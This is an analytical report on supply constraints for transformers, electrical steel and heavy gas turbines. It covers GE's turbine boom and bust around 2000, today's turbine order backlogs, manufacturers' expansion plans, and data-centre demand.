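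Butler Works also cannot supply everything that American factories want. The 2020 investigation found that the country made too little of some high-quality grades and none of others. Amorphous metal, which is cooled by about a million degrees per second so that it forms no crystals, is an even more efficient alternative. But it is harder to shape into cores, and manufacturers mostly use it in small transformers of up to 1 MVA.

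Government rules on distribution transformers, the small ones near homes and businesses, affect the supply of steel for large transformers. The US Department of Energy first proposed an efficiency standard that would have pushed about 95 per cent of distribution transformers to amorphous metal. Its final rule of April 2024 let about 75 per cent of the market keep using grain-oriented steel, according to Wood Mackenzie. McCormick (2026) reported in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* that the department was reconsidering that rule in August 2026, and that Butler Works was still the only American producer of grain-oriented steel. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a mill has to guess what the department will require years later.

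Adding electrical steel capacity takes years. In August 2023, JFE and the Indian company JSW Steel agreed to build a plant in India for about 55 billion rupees (roughly $660 million). They planned to reach full production in the 2027 financial year, three to four years later. JFE already knew how to make the steel, so a newcomer would probably need longer. A transformer factory also takes about three to four years to open. But if steelmakers wait for orders from the new transformer factories before expanding, those factories could stand partly idle while the mills add capacity.

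So far, electrical steel seems to have affected the price of transformers more than their lead times. Steel prices eased after peaking in late 2023, according to Chopra and Boucher, yet lead times for power transformers were still about a year and a half longer in 2025 than in 2021. If core steel had been the main limit on transformer production, lead times should have shortened noticeably as steel got cheaper. Steel could become the main limit once more transformer factories open.

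### How long new factories take

| Project | Cost | Announced | Planned first production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million, later $421 million | February 2024 | early 2027 | about 3 years |
| Hitachi Energy, Vaasa, Finland | about $180 million | April 2024 | 2027 | about 3 years |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Ulsan in South Korea and Alabama | almost 400 billion won (about $270 million) | January 2025 | 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
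| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | September 2025 | second half of 2028 | about 3 years |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | September 2026 | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |

None of these factories was due to open before 2027, so the intervals are only planned. They exclude the time from the company's decision to its announcement and from the first transformer to full output. Hitachi told Manufacturing Dive that the Virginia plant would not reach full production right away but would "ramp up fairly quickly". According to Hitachi (2025), the plant will be the largest power transformer factory in the country.

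The Mississippi plant will make units of 10 to 160 MVA and double Hitachi's American output of small and medium-sized power transformers (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives the plant's cost and dates. Few of its products will count as large power transformers, but each medium-sized unit bought there means one fewer order at other factories.

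Companies are also enlarging existing plants. Hitachi is spending 270 million Canadian dollars to almost triple its output of large transformers at Varennes in Quebec. Virginia Transformer planned to raise output in Georgia by 70 per cent for only $40 million. By 2024 Virginia Transformer and another maker, WEG, had opened new plants. Hitachi is also expanding factories in Germany, Sweden and Spain, and Rystad expects Europe to add more than 50 GVA of capacity by 2028.

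The preview of Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reported $7 billion of investment in transformers and other grid equipment worldwide in 2023 and 2024, and at least 50 new plants and expansions by 25 manufacturers. Most were due for completion between 2025 and 2027.

A new transformer factory thus takes about as long to build as the second press at Muroran, partly because its own machinery has a long lead time. A Hitachi Energy executive told pv magazine (*Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026) that specialised equipment for a transformer plant can take two to four years to arrive. New engineers also need time to learn to design transformers to order. An economy that doubles every two years would grow 2.8-fold in the three years between announcement and opening.

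### Why manufacturers waited

Hitachi took even longer to announce the biggest American factory. Lead times began to rise in 2021, but the company did not announce its Virginia plant until September 2025. If the plant opens on schedule in 2028, buyers will have waited about seven years for it, with only three of those years spent building and equipping it.

NIAC found that manufacturers fear another slump, which explains much of this hesitation. They cut capacity during an earlier period of weak demand, when buyers could get a transformer within months. Recovering the cost of a factory can take decades, according to Chopra and Boucher, but under some forecasts the shortage of certain transformer types will be nearly over by 2030.

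In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, said he expected a good market for the next 10 to 15 years, but that Hitachi invested only where existing orders or long-term agreements secured the output. The company seems to want its customers to carry most of the risk, even though it expects demand to last.

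Existing manufacturers also earn more while transformers are scarce. Wood Mackenzie found that margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020 and now made up about 20 per cent of a transformer's cost. Suppose a transformer that cost 100 in 2020 now costs 175. The margin would have risen from about 9 to 35, which is about a third of the total increase. Chopra and Boucher argue that full order books and high margins reduce manufacturers' motivation to expand.

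However, high margins should attract competitors and encourage existing makers to take each other's customers. The more than 260 companies in the business worldwide could hardly all agree to hold back. The recent announcements suggest that high prices do lead to new factories, but only after several years, once manufacturers are convinced that demand will last. In the meantime, the cost of entering the market and buyers' lists of approved suppliers protect the established companies.

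A shortage of skilled workers is probably the tightest limit on output at existing factories. Manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that shortages of technical staff and raw materials were holding back expansion, and Rystad still described skilled labour as a problem in 2026. A company can hire winders faster than it can build a factory hall, but new winders make more mistakes, and a mistake found only in the final tests can delay a transformer by weeks. Manufacturers also have little reason to train large numbers of people for a boom they expect to end.

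### Standard designs and framework orders

Buyers could help shorten lead times by ordering fewer types of transformer. A factory that builds the same design repeatedly saves engineering time, and its winders make fewer mistakes. The best evidence is the old lead-time range of 30 to 60 weeks, in which buyers who regularly reordered a proven design got their transformers sooner. Size also affected lead times within that range, so repetition alone must have saved less than 30 weeks.

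Standardisation would matter more if it raised the output of existing factories. If it had let them make a fifth more transformers with the same staff, demand in 2025 would have been 16 per cent above supply instead of 39 per cent (1.39 ÷ 1.2 = 1.16). That would have removed more than half of the shortage without new factories, but nobody has shown that a gain of this size is possible. Much of the industry remains weakly standardised, according to Yao and Dvorkin, although some companies are working on modular designs.

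Utilities can replace a failed transformer quickly if they have already had a standard spare built that suits many sites. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners tested a replacement transformer made up of three smaller units, each light enough to travel by road. They moved it from St Louis to Houston and had it working in less than a week. Interchangeable transformers would also let utilities share spares and buy from whichever factory had room.

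Utilities have reasons to resist standard transformer designs. A new transformer has to fit the space, foundations and connections of an old substation, and each utility has crews and spare parts for the equipment it already owns. A standard unit may also be larger or waste more electricity than one designed for the site. These drawbacks are much easier to justify when a custom-built transformer takes three years to arrive than they were when it took less than a year.

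Utilities can place framework orders without agreeing on a design. A utility commits to buying a certain number of transformers over several years and at first gives only their basic ratings. In the arrangement Wood Mackenzie describes, mainly for smaller transformers, the utility and the manufacturer settle the details and the price 16 weeks before production, so the design work happens while the order is in the queue. Wood Mackenzie found that utilities with such close relationships with manufacturers had coped better with long waits than others.

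That is partly because they moved ahead of other buyers, which does not increase the total supply. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins expects factories to serve whoever pays the most, and asked whether that would be a small utility or "a big data center corporation". But framework orders also give manufacturers the secure demand that Hitachi requires before it builds. If buyers had signed more of these orders in 2021 or 2022, some of the factories due in 2027 and 2028 might already be open. In an AI-driven boom, data centre companies could afford to sign such orders immediately. The new factories would still take about three years to open unless someone also found a faster way to supply their machinery and train their staff.

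## The gas turbine boom and collapse around 2000

Between 1996 and 2001, General Electric (GE), whose turbine business is now part of GE Vernova, roughly quadrupled output at its main gas turbine factory without enlarging the plant. American demand then collapsed, and a second, slower slump followed in the 2010s. Manufacturers still consider both slumps when deciding how much to expand. But GE profited greatly from the first boom, even after the crash, so its losses do not fully explain the industry's caution.

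### Why everyone wanted a turbine

American electric utilities had long been regulated monopolies that built power stations only when regulators approved the spending. In the 1990s many states began to open their electricity markets to competition, which allowed independent companies to build "merchant" power stations. These sell electricity at the market price without a guaranteed buyer. Most of the companies chose natural gas. It had been cheap for years, and gas-fired stations were quicker and cheaper to build than coal or nuclear ones, according to *More than just hot air*, an article from 2001.

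High electricity prices encouraged them further. Anthony Brough, who runs the turbine consultancy Dora Partners, told Latitude Media that the trading company Enron had pushed up prices in California, Texas and elsewhere, while companies new to deregulated markets panicked. He thought at least half of the demand for turbines was artificial.

By 2001 developers planned to add 380 gigawatts (GW) of merchant power stations to a national total of 750 GW, according to Sansom and Schaal in *Why it happened*. Electricity demand was growing by only 2 to 3 per cent a year, and at that rate the country would have needed 14 to 21 years to use the new capacity, unless it closed many old stations.

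Turbines were scarce, so companies bought them in bulk, often before they had particular projects for them. GE's *Final Results* for 2000 lists an order from Southern Energy for 48 gas turbines and another from PSEG Power for 23. Manufacturers rationed their factory space and made customers sign reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, according to *Footnote to History*, a note based on a 2011 article by Harry Jaeger and William Owen.

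In 2001 GE was taking orders for delivery as late as 2004, although a turbine took about 18 months to build. Some buyers avoided the wait by finding used or stored turbines. In *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market*, Franus describes a power station in Georgia that bought three used machines from Argentina and had them converted to the American grid frequency. Colorado Springs Utilities bought two new turbines that had been in storage for about six years.

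### How fast output rose

GE's factory in Greenville, South Carolina, built 68 turbines in 1996, and GE expected it to build more than 275 in 2001. At that rate, output would double every two and a half years. But orders surged only in 1998, so most of the growth probably came in the last three years. If the factory was still building 68 turbines a year in 1998, its output would have doubled every 18 months after that, which is as fast as a whole AI-driven economy grows in some models.

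The 2001 figure was a forecast, but the increase was real. In 2002 GE shipped 323 heavy-duty gas turbines, 244 of them from Greenville.

Worldwide production grew more slowly. Franus estimated that manufacturers built about 750 gas turbines for power generation in 1998 and 1,200 in 2000, a pace that would double output in three years. His count includes machines as small as 200 kilowatts, so it is a weaker guide to heavy turbines than GE's figures.

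Estimates of orders in gigawatts vary, probably because they cover different sizes of machine or different regions. *Footnote to History* reports that annual sales passed 60 GW at the peak, compared with 9 to 10 GW in the previous boom of the mid-1980s. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, implies a peak of more than 100 GW. On either figure, the industry did much more than restart idle factories.

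The table shows the boom in GE's accounts. The 1999 orders come from GE's *4th Quarter & Final Results*, which reports that they were 33 per cent above the previous year's record.

| Year | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.0 billion | $11.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 14% |
| 2000 | $23.6 billion | $15.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 17% |
| 2001 | $24.5 billion | $21.0 billion | $4.9 billion | 23% |
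| 2002 | $14.2 billion | $23.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 27% |
| 2003 | $15.4 billion | $19.1 billion | $4.1 billion | 22% |

These figures cover GE's whole power equipment and services business, not just gas turbines. GE also changed what the division included in 2004, so the orders for 2003 are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### More turbines from the same factory

GE hired 600 people at Greenville, bringing the workforce to about 2,700 in 2001. Teams of workers then looked for bottlenecks in production. The blades on one machine that cut slots in rotors kept going blunt. The team considered new blades and a different cutting speed, but found it cheapest to change the lubricant. Hundreds of similar projects raised the factory's capacity. In its annual report for 2001, GE said it had cut the time for some processes by up to 45 per cent. Much of the production time was therefore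 not physically necessary, at least when the boom began.

GE had also invested in a new generation of turbines, the F class, in the mid-1990s, when hardly anyone was buying and GE did not know a boom was coming. Its television and plastics businesses were doing well enough to pay for this. When orders arrived, GE already had a design to sell and a factory to build it in, so it could fill them much sooner than a company starting from nothing.

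Turbine makers buy many of their blades from specialist foundries. A turbine cannot ship without its blades, so these foundries must have raised their output too, perhaps partly by putting other customers' orders aside. They also cast parts for aircraft engines, so they have less capacity for turbine blades when aviation is booming.

Growth in GE's turbine output was already slowing before demand fell. In the last quarter of 2001, GE delivered 86 heavy-duty turbines, only 18 per cent more than a year earlier, even though its backlog was still growing. According to GE, it shipped 85 in the next quarter, an annual rate of about 340. The factory may have run out of easy improvements, and GE may also not have wanted to raise output further. John Rice, who ran the power business, said in 2001 that he did not expect orders to continue at that level, and that GE could handle a slowdown because it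 had raised output without expanding the plant. To keep doubling output, GE would almost certainly have had to build new factories.

### The orders stop

In October 2001 American regulators announced an investigation into Enron, which went bankrupt that December. Sansom and Schaal reported that developers dropped almost a quarter of their planned merchant capacity within six months of the announcement. Lenders became more cautious, and wholesale electricity prices had fallen.

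GE's 20 largest customers accounted for 70 per cent of its demand. By December 2001 they had asked to reschedule turbine deliveries due between 2002 and 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). Several big power companies, including Calpine and Dynegy, were cutting or postponing investment. GE prepared for its power business's profit to fall by $500 million in 2003, but it fell by about $2.2 billion.

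Other forecasts were much further off. Around the start of 2001, Franus expected world production to keep rising until 2006 and reach 2,075 machines a year. But GE's orders fell by 42 per cent in 2002. GE sold 175 large heavy-duty turbines in 2003 and 122 in 2004, 62 per cent fewer than in 2002. It had forecast a larger fall, of 80 per cent or more, according to EE Power's *GE Power Systems to cut 1000 jobs*.

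Several of the buyers went bankrupt. Southern Energy, which had ordered the 48 turbines, changed its name to Mirant and filed for bankruptcy in July 2003. NRG Energy, which later reserved reactor forgings in the nuclear boom of 2008, had filed in May 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. According to Brough, even large regulated utilities had to cancel orders or take turbines they did not need and resell them.

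GE's accounts suggest that customers cancelled fewer orders than the scale of the crash might imply. According to GE, its power business began 2002 with a backlog of $28.9 billion, took $14.2 billion in new orders and had revenue of $22.9 billion. Those figures imply a year-end backlog of about $20.2 billion, but GE reported $16.7 billion. The missing $3.5 billion, about an eighth of the original backlog, was probably mostly cancellations. The same calculation for 2001, before large-scale cancellations began, comes within half a billion dollars of the reported backlog.

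Most buyers apparently paid for what they had ordered, whether or not they still needed it. Brough's estimate that at least half the demand was artificial could still be right, because a company can take delivery of a turbine for a power station that is not needed. Non-refundable deposits did not prevent this during the boom. Buyers who pay deposits today are likewise serious, but they may still have misjudged future demand.

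### Who paid for the bust

GE's power business stayed profitable in these years. Its contracts required customers who cancelled to pay a termination fee, which GE expected to cover at least what it had already spent. After costs, these fees brought in $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, according to GE. Even in 2003, the business earned more than two and a half times its 1999 profit.

Siemens also did well. It had bought the turbine business of its American rival Westinghouse just before the boom and quickly recovered the cost. Alstom of France fared much worse, but largely because of faults in large turbines it had taken over from the Swiss-Swedish company ABB. Repairs and compensation cost it billions of euros, and the French government helped rescue it in 2003.

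The collapse hurt workers more. Employment at Greenville peaked at 3,150, and GE announced in July 2002 that it would cut up to 1,000 jobs. About three years later, the journalist Jim DuPlessis reported that more than 600 of those jobs were gone. GE avoided deeper cuts by moving other work to the site, including wind turbines, aircraft engine parts and engineering design. The energy businesses there were spending only a few million dollars a year on new equipment. That made sense for a half-empty factory, but together with the job cuts it meant that Greenville would have older machines and fewer experienced turbine builders when demand returned.

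Foundries that supplied the blades were probably more exposed than GE. They could recover the cost of new furnaces only if they had negotiated similar cancellation terms with the turbine makers or found other customers. Aviation was the obvious alternative market, but airlines were also in crisis after the attacks of September 2001.

The lesson of the first bust for turbine makers is that expansion need not lose money. GE did well because it expanded cheaply and could shrink again without writing off a new factory. Japan Steel Works, by contrast, later built a new forging shop for the nuclear boom and had to write off much of it. A manufacturer that has studied both cases would probably try to get more out of its existing plants first, and build a new one only if customers shared the risk.

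### The second slump

Orders later recovered, mostly outside the United States. In 2011 customers worldwide ordered 75 GW of gas turbines, the most since 2000, according to *An explosion of orders for gas turbines* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2012). Demand then fell again, more slowly but for longer. Between 2012 and 2020, annual orders dropped by 42 per cent in capacity and 67 per cent in number, according to Brough's *Gas turbine sales remain flat* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2021).

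GE shipped 102 gas turbines in 2017, less than a third of its heavy-duty total in 2002, and expected to ship far fewer in 2018. It announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business and planned to reduce its factories, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*.

In October 2018 GE warned that it would write off almost all of the roughly $23 billion of goodwill in its power business. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another business above the value of its identifiable assets. Much of GE's came from buying Alstom's power business in 2015, when the market was already weakening. The write-down was an admission that GE had misjudged future demand, but it was not the cost of building too many turbine factories, so it is better evidence against buying a competitor late in a boom than against adding a production line.

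Even so, managers who went through the second slump have good reason to be careful. It lasted most of a decade, and cancellation fees from an earlier rush of orders could not have carried them through it. Brough calls the manufacturers' current mood "guarded optimism". He considers demand more realistic now than in 2000, although many people believed in that boom too.

### Are today's turbines harder to build?

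The boom of 2000 would be a poor guide if modern turbines were much harder to make, and they are certainly larger. Franus described machines of 125 to 180 megawatts (MW) as a very popular size. In 2024, machines above 225 MW made up about 80 per cent of the capacity ordered, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report* (2025).

They also run hotter. According to Franus, raising the temperature of the gas entering the turbine from about 1,316 °C to 1,427 °C increased the efficiency of a combined gas and steam power station from 56 to almost 60 per cent. The metal would soften or melt at these temperatures without protection, so manufacturers need better alloys and coatings, and blades with intricate internal cooling channels. Larger single-crystal blades also take longer to grow and have more places for flaws to form, so the foundry may have to reject more of them.

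The change, however, extends the technology of 2000 rather than introducing a completely new one. The F-class machines of the boom already needed advanced castings. A new model that GE introduced in 1999 raised the output of a power station with one of its F-class turbines from about 200 MW to more than 280 MW. GE then spent $2 billion developing its current HA turbines, which went on sale in 2014, according to E&E News' *The wonder and woe of GE's turbine business*.

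One advantage of larger machines is that a buyer who needs 400 MW may now order one turbine instead of two or three, so the factory assembles fewer rotors and the foundry casts fewer blades. It is unclear whether this makes up for each blade being harder to make.

GE Vernova planned to make 70 to 80 heavy-duty turbines a year at Greenville from late 2026, less than a third of the number the plant shipped in 2002. The difference in generating capacity is smaller. GE Vernova plans to ship about 20 GW a year from 2027, whereas Greenville shipped more than 24 GW in 2002 even if its turbines averaged only 100 MW. More difficult castings and the loss of workers and floor space at Greenville after the bust may explain some of the difference. But the company once built far more turbines at the same site, after only a few years of rapid growth, so its present target is unlikely to be close to a physical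 limit.

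## Heavy gas turbines since 2023

Orders for heavy gas turbines began to surge at the end of 2023, and by mid-2026 a new buyer could expect to wait about five years. Manufacturers plan to raise world output by about half by 2030. Until about 2028, the increase depends mainly on how many cast blades and forged rotor parts their suppliers can deliver. After that, manufacturers could probably expand faster than planned, but they doubt that demand will last, and they earn more while turbines are scarce.

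Few people in the industry expected the surge in demand. A Siemens Energy executive recalled in POWER Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch* that gas turbines "were dead in 2022–2023".

### Growing a blade from one crystal

The hardest parts to make are the blades in the first rows behind the burners. In the most advanced turbines, the gas that hits them is hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy. The blades spin at 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute, depending on the frequency of the grid. At the higher speed, a 10-kilogram blade whose centre is 1.2 metres from the axis pulls on the rotor with a force equal to the weight of about 170 tonnes.

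Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals. Under heat and load, the metal slowly stretches, and cracks form along the boundaries between the crystals. Blades that face the most demanding conditions are therefore made of a single crystal, which has no boundaries. Blades in cooler rows can be made of several long crystals or many small ones.

To cast a blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages and moulds wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers dip the wax into ceramic slurry repeatedly to build up a shell, then melt the wax out. They pour molten alloy into the hot shell in a vacuum furnace, then slowly lower the shell out of the heated zone so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow, but a narrow corkscrew passage at the bottom lets only one through, and that crystal fills the mould.

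The shell typically moves a few millimetres a minute. At two millimetres a minute, a 50-centimetre blade takes just over four hours to solidify. Moving it faster can start new crystals, which would ruin the blade. But a foundry can run many furnaces side by side, so the minimum solidification time does little to limit annual output.

The foundry then dissolves the core, heat-treats the blade to strengthen it, and checks it with X-rays. Machinists shape the root that fits into the rotor and drill small holes that let cooling air spread over the surface. A coating shop adds a metal layer that resists corrosion and a ceramic layer that keeps out heat. Much can go wrong. If the core shifts slightly, for instance, one wall of the blade comes out too thin.

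Experience matters so much partly because it helps foundries cast fewer defective blades. Suppose a new foundry casts 100 blades a week and scraps 40. If it learns to scrap only 20, it delivers a third more blades from the same furnaces.

The blades fit into slots around the edges of forged discs, which the turbine maker bolts or welds together to form the rotor. A disc must hold its blades at full speed for decades, and if it burst, the casing might not contain the pieces. Forges make discs in much the same way as reactor parts, and some forges make both, including the one at Muroran.

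At the turbine factory, crews fit the blades to the rotor and spin it to check and correct its balance. They lower the rotor into the bottom half of the casing, adjust the narrow gap around the blade tips and close the top half. This work needs heavy cranes and skilled workers, but much of it resembles the assembly of other large machines.

### Blades and rotors run short before factory space

Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters make most Western turbine blades and vanes (the fixed blades that steer the gas), according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*. The three big turbine makers rely mainly on Howmet and Precision Castparts for many of the scarcest parts, according to Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*. Aircraft engines require the same foundry skills,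 and airlines also face long waits for new planes.

Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts later at the power station, according to John Shingledecker and Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (*Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, POWER Magazine). The factories evidently had enough assembly space but were short of rotors and blades.

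BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which covers 44 assembly plants, likewise finds that the stages before final assembly now limit output. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* reports that Siemens Energy even began converting a gas turbine factory to make large power transformers. GE Vernova's Greenville plant once shipped far more turbines a year than it now plans to, though they were smaller.

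Turbine factories still need more equipment. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines by July 2026 and expected to reach about 400 by year-end, according to Turbomachinery International's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). But the company put them in existing plants, and much of the capacity it plans to add by 2030 will fit there too.

Adding a supplier is slow because the turbine maker has to qualify each one for each part. Single-crystal blades are especially difficult. For large forgings, a new supplier may not help much even after qualification. Shingledecker and Noble point out that few forges can make them and that many of these already work for several turbine makers. If Siemens Energy qualified a forge that was already busy with GE Vernova's orders, it might get rotors sooner but would delay GE Vernova's.

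New turbines also compete for blades with turbines already in service. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova had 130 of its largest model, the HA, running in mid-2026 and another 195 under contract. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says that an HA in continuous use needs a major overhaul every four years. If all of them ran continuously, the company would have to overhaul about 33 a year now and about 81 a year once all 325 are in service. Siemens Energy is expanding its own casting of parts in Tampa, Florida, but expects the vast majority of them to go to existing turbines.

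### The order books in 2026

GE Vernova counts firm orders and slot reservations together as capacity under contract. The total was 46 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024, according to Renewable Energy Industry. *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Levin, 2026) reports 100 GW in March 2026, more than double the total 15 months earlier. By the end of June it was 116 GW.

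| Maker, end of June 2026 | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Yearly output | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 63 GW | about 20 GW from the third quarter | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 26 GW | 15 to 16 GW | from about 35 large turbines in fiscal 2026 to more than 50 in fiscal 2028 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW, large turbines only | – | roughly 8 GW (estimate) | at least 30 per cent more by fiscal 2028, later about double the 2024 level |

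The estimate for Mitsubishi comes from its order book. The company began the quarter with 33 GW of orders, booked another 4 GW and ended with 35 GW, so it apparently delivered about 2 GW, a rate of 8 GW a year. A single quarter is weak evidence, but the resulting total for the three companies, about 44 GW a year, roughly matches the capacity BloombergNEF's figures give them. That is two-thirds of the world total of 67 GW.

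The three companies had 246 GW under contract, which is more than five and a half years of work at that rate. They expect to deliver sooner because they are expanding. Siemens Energy quotes lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). Mitsubishi expects to deliver most of its latest orders between 2028 and 2030, and buyers now negotiating with it would typically get their turbines in 2030 or 2031.

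GE Vernova's third-quarter results suggest that new business has slowed a little. The company signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It signed about 20 GW in the first quarter and, judging by the change in its total, about 19 GW in the second, which leaves about 13 GW for the third. The title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also suggests a slowdown. Still, 13 GW is more than twice what GE Vernova could ship in a quarter, and the company's year-end forecast was up from 125 GW in July.

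Orders also exceed capacity across the industry. Wood Mackenzie reports about 110 GW of orders and 60 to 70 GW of manufacturing capacity. Mitsubishi puts worldwide orders for power-generation turbines in 2025 at 96 GW.

Prices have risen sharply as a result. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt on orders in 2026 to be almost 50 per cent higher than in 2025.

### How long 116 gigawatts would take

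GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in June 2026. At 20 GW a year, it would need 5.8 years to deliver it all, finishing in spring 2032. If it expands as planned, it would finish more than a year earlier.

| Period | Output | Basis | Still to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | half a year at 20 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | interpolated | 84 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | company target | 60 GW |
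| 2029 | 27 GW | interpolated | 33 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | company target | 3 GW |

At 30 GW a year, the last 3 GW would take about five weeks, so the company would clear the queue in early February 2031. This fits its sales schedule, since in July 2026 it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

The result depends on how many reservations become orders. If GE Vernova built only its 53 GW of firm orders, it would finish in late 2028. If a tenth of the reservations lapsed, it would finish the remaining backlog about two and a half months sooner than in the table. If half lapsed, it would finish in January 2030, a year sooner. Few reservations have lapsed at Siemens Energy so far, but that record comes from a rising market.

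Half a year of new contracts has added about nine months to the queue. If GE Vernova starts 2027 with 130 GW under contract and follows the same plan, it will need until about November 2031 to clear the queue, even if nobody orders another turbine.

Production takes less than half of the wait. If a turbine still takes about 18 months to build, as it did in 2001, a buyer who waits five years spends about three and a half years in the queue. After delivery, a heavy turbine may need another 18 months of site work, so GE Vernova expects machines shipped in 2030 or 2031 to start running in 2032 or 2033. The company sells smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines to customers who need some power sooner.

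### How much of the demand comes from data centres

About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data centre operators, according to ServerNews, but this is only a rough guide to their share in gigawatts.

Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, calls conventional power companies his main source of growth. In August 2026 he estimated that the world would buy 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines above 10 megawatts (MW) each year, with about half going to the United States. Patel reports that data centres could add up to 20 GW. If all of that were additional to Bruch's estimate, it would be about 15 per cent of the total.

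These figures leave out much of the influence of AI, because utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres. According to Shingledecker and Noble, data centre developers mostly want machines of 30 to 100 MW and do not usually compete for the largest turbines themselves. But a utility that expects a large data centre to connect to its grid may order a 400 MW turbine, and the manufacturer will list the buyer as a utility.

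American orders for heavy gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the previous two decades, according to S&P Global. Such a jump is hard to explain without data centres, though American utilities would still want many new turbines if data centre growth slowed.

### Why manufacturers are not tripling output

BloombergNEF expects world turbine manufacturing capacity to rise from 67 GW to 102 GW by 2030, with almost all of the increase coming from expansions at existing factories. Over four years, that is growth of 11 per cent a year, which would double output in about six and a half years. This is far too slow for AI timescales. GE expanded production at Greenville much faster before 2001, so the modest plans need an explanation.

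Manufacturers most often name suppliers as the constraint. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power said the constraint was now supply chains rather than capital or demand. GE Vernova's timetable supports his account. Castings and forgings arriving in 2027 will let it reach 24 GW in 2028, and it is using customers' advance payments to secure supplier capacity for its 30 GW target.

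But Siemens Energy's position is harder to explain this way. Castings and forgings were a major concern for the company around the start of 2026. By August, Bruch said it had made substantial progress on them, though he expected "teething pains" for several more quarters. If suppliers had been the main limit, this progress should have led the company to plan for more turbines, but Bruch saw no reason to change the existing plan. He hoped to get perhaps one or two extra turbines from robots, AI and other improvements on the shop floor.

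Labour is another common explanation. The turbine engineers Klaus Brun and Rainer Kurz argue in Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) that a skilled workforce takes years to build and that extra shifts raise output only marginally. They add that many old plants have closed and that machinery for new ones also takes a long time to arrive. GE Vernova started hiring and training people about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 GW. This suggests that labour in its own factories could not alone delay the next 10 GW until 2030. Foundries may need longer to train people, because so much depends on reducing the number of rejected blades.

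Manufacturers also say they fear building too much. Semafor reported that Mitsubishi Power expected technology companies to cancel some of the orders they had placed to secure a spot in the queue, and was planning to raise production by only about 30 per cent. One of its executives said that planning for all the forecast data centre growth would mean "you're going to overbuild your capacity".

Manufacturers' demand forecasts differ enough to make overcapacity a serious risk. Mitsubishi expects orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years, while Bruch expects 110 to 120 GW, though the two companies may not count exactly the same turbines. If Mitsubishi is right, almost a third of the 102 GW of capacity planned for 2030 could stand idle, whereas Bruch's forecast exceeds that capacity. BloombergNEF warns that weaker demand from AI, delays in building power stations or cheaper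 batteries could bring back overcapacity.

Tripling output would be reckless on either forecast. If the big three went from 44 to 132 GW a year, they would fill their 246 GW of contracts in less than two years. They would then need more orders than Bruch expects for the entire industry to keep their factories busy.

Manufacturers may also be less keen to expand because, as with transformers, scarcity keeps their order books full and their margins high. Siemens Energy's Bruch said, "we prioritize value over volume", and the company's new orders carry higher margins than its older ones. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said the company was being selective about projects and would not immediately seek twice as many orders when it doubled capacity.

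An invented example shows how this could affect a company's plans. A maker sells 20 GW a year at 150 per gigawatt, and each gigawatt costs it 80, so it makes a profit of 1,400. If it triples output and the price falls to 100, its profit falls to 1,200, and it also has to pay for the new factories. If it raises output by half and the price falls to 140, its profit rises to 1,800. The maker would therefore choose to raise output by half, which is about as much as real makers plan to.

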